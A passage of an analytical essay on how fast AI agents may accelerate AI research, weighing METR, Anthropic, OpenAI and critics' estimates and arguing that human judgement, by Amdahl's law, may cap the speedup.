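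Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute says that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These misses are good reason to take early dates more seriously for tasks that a program can score. They are weaker evidence about choosing research questions, which neither the benchmarks nor METR's estimate covers.

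thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no strong evidence of obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said that its understanding of them had changed several times during the investigation and that it had little confidence in this conclusion. An extrapolation from speed also assumes that agents will take over the remaining human decisions as easily as they took over the coding.

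### Whether judgement will improve as execution did

The main argument for that assumption is that execution once looked difficult too, and the early failures did not reflect a lasting limit. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later.

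Anthropic's next-step study comes closest to a similar curve for judgement. In cases where a researcher had gone off course, Claude suggested a better next step 51% of the time at first and 64% of the time about five months later. If the odds kept growing at that rate, Claude would suggest the better step in 90% of such cases after another 15 months. But the study was small, so the true rate of improvement could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the measured rate. It also tested only the choice of subgoals.

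Companies also have good reasons to improve their agents' judgement, and plenty of material to train it with. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so an agent that needed fewer human decisions could get much more done. Every time a researcher corrects an agent, stops it or picks one of its proposals, the company gets another example of human judgement. Training on these examples could teach a model to predict its researchers' decisions, though it would learn their standards and not necessarily better ones.

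Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that judgement will follow so easily, citing Amdahl's law and the shadow evaluations, in which agents ran experiments well but misjudged the results. METR, using much the same reasoning about who does what, thinks people could keep control of the direction of research while progress sped up massively.

How much these views conflict depends on how much of a project's time human judgement takes. If people only had to choose the direction, and this took 5% of the time, a project could go at most 20 times faster, even if everything else were instantaneous. If they also had to judge whether each experiment tested its hypothesis and what to do after it failed, their share might be 50%, and the project could never go more than twice as fast. The shadow evaluations suggest the larger share is closer to the truth, since the agents needed judgement long after they had received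 a good question. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace is compatible with both a low ceiling that Anthropic has nearly reached and a high one that it is still far from. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further.

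OpenAI counts how often researchers step in, but it counts supplying a missing password the same as telling the agent that it is studying the wrong thing. If companies reported the two kinds of intervention separately, outsiders could see whether agents need fewer corrections to their judgement as models improve, or only less practical help.
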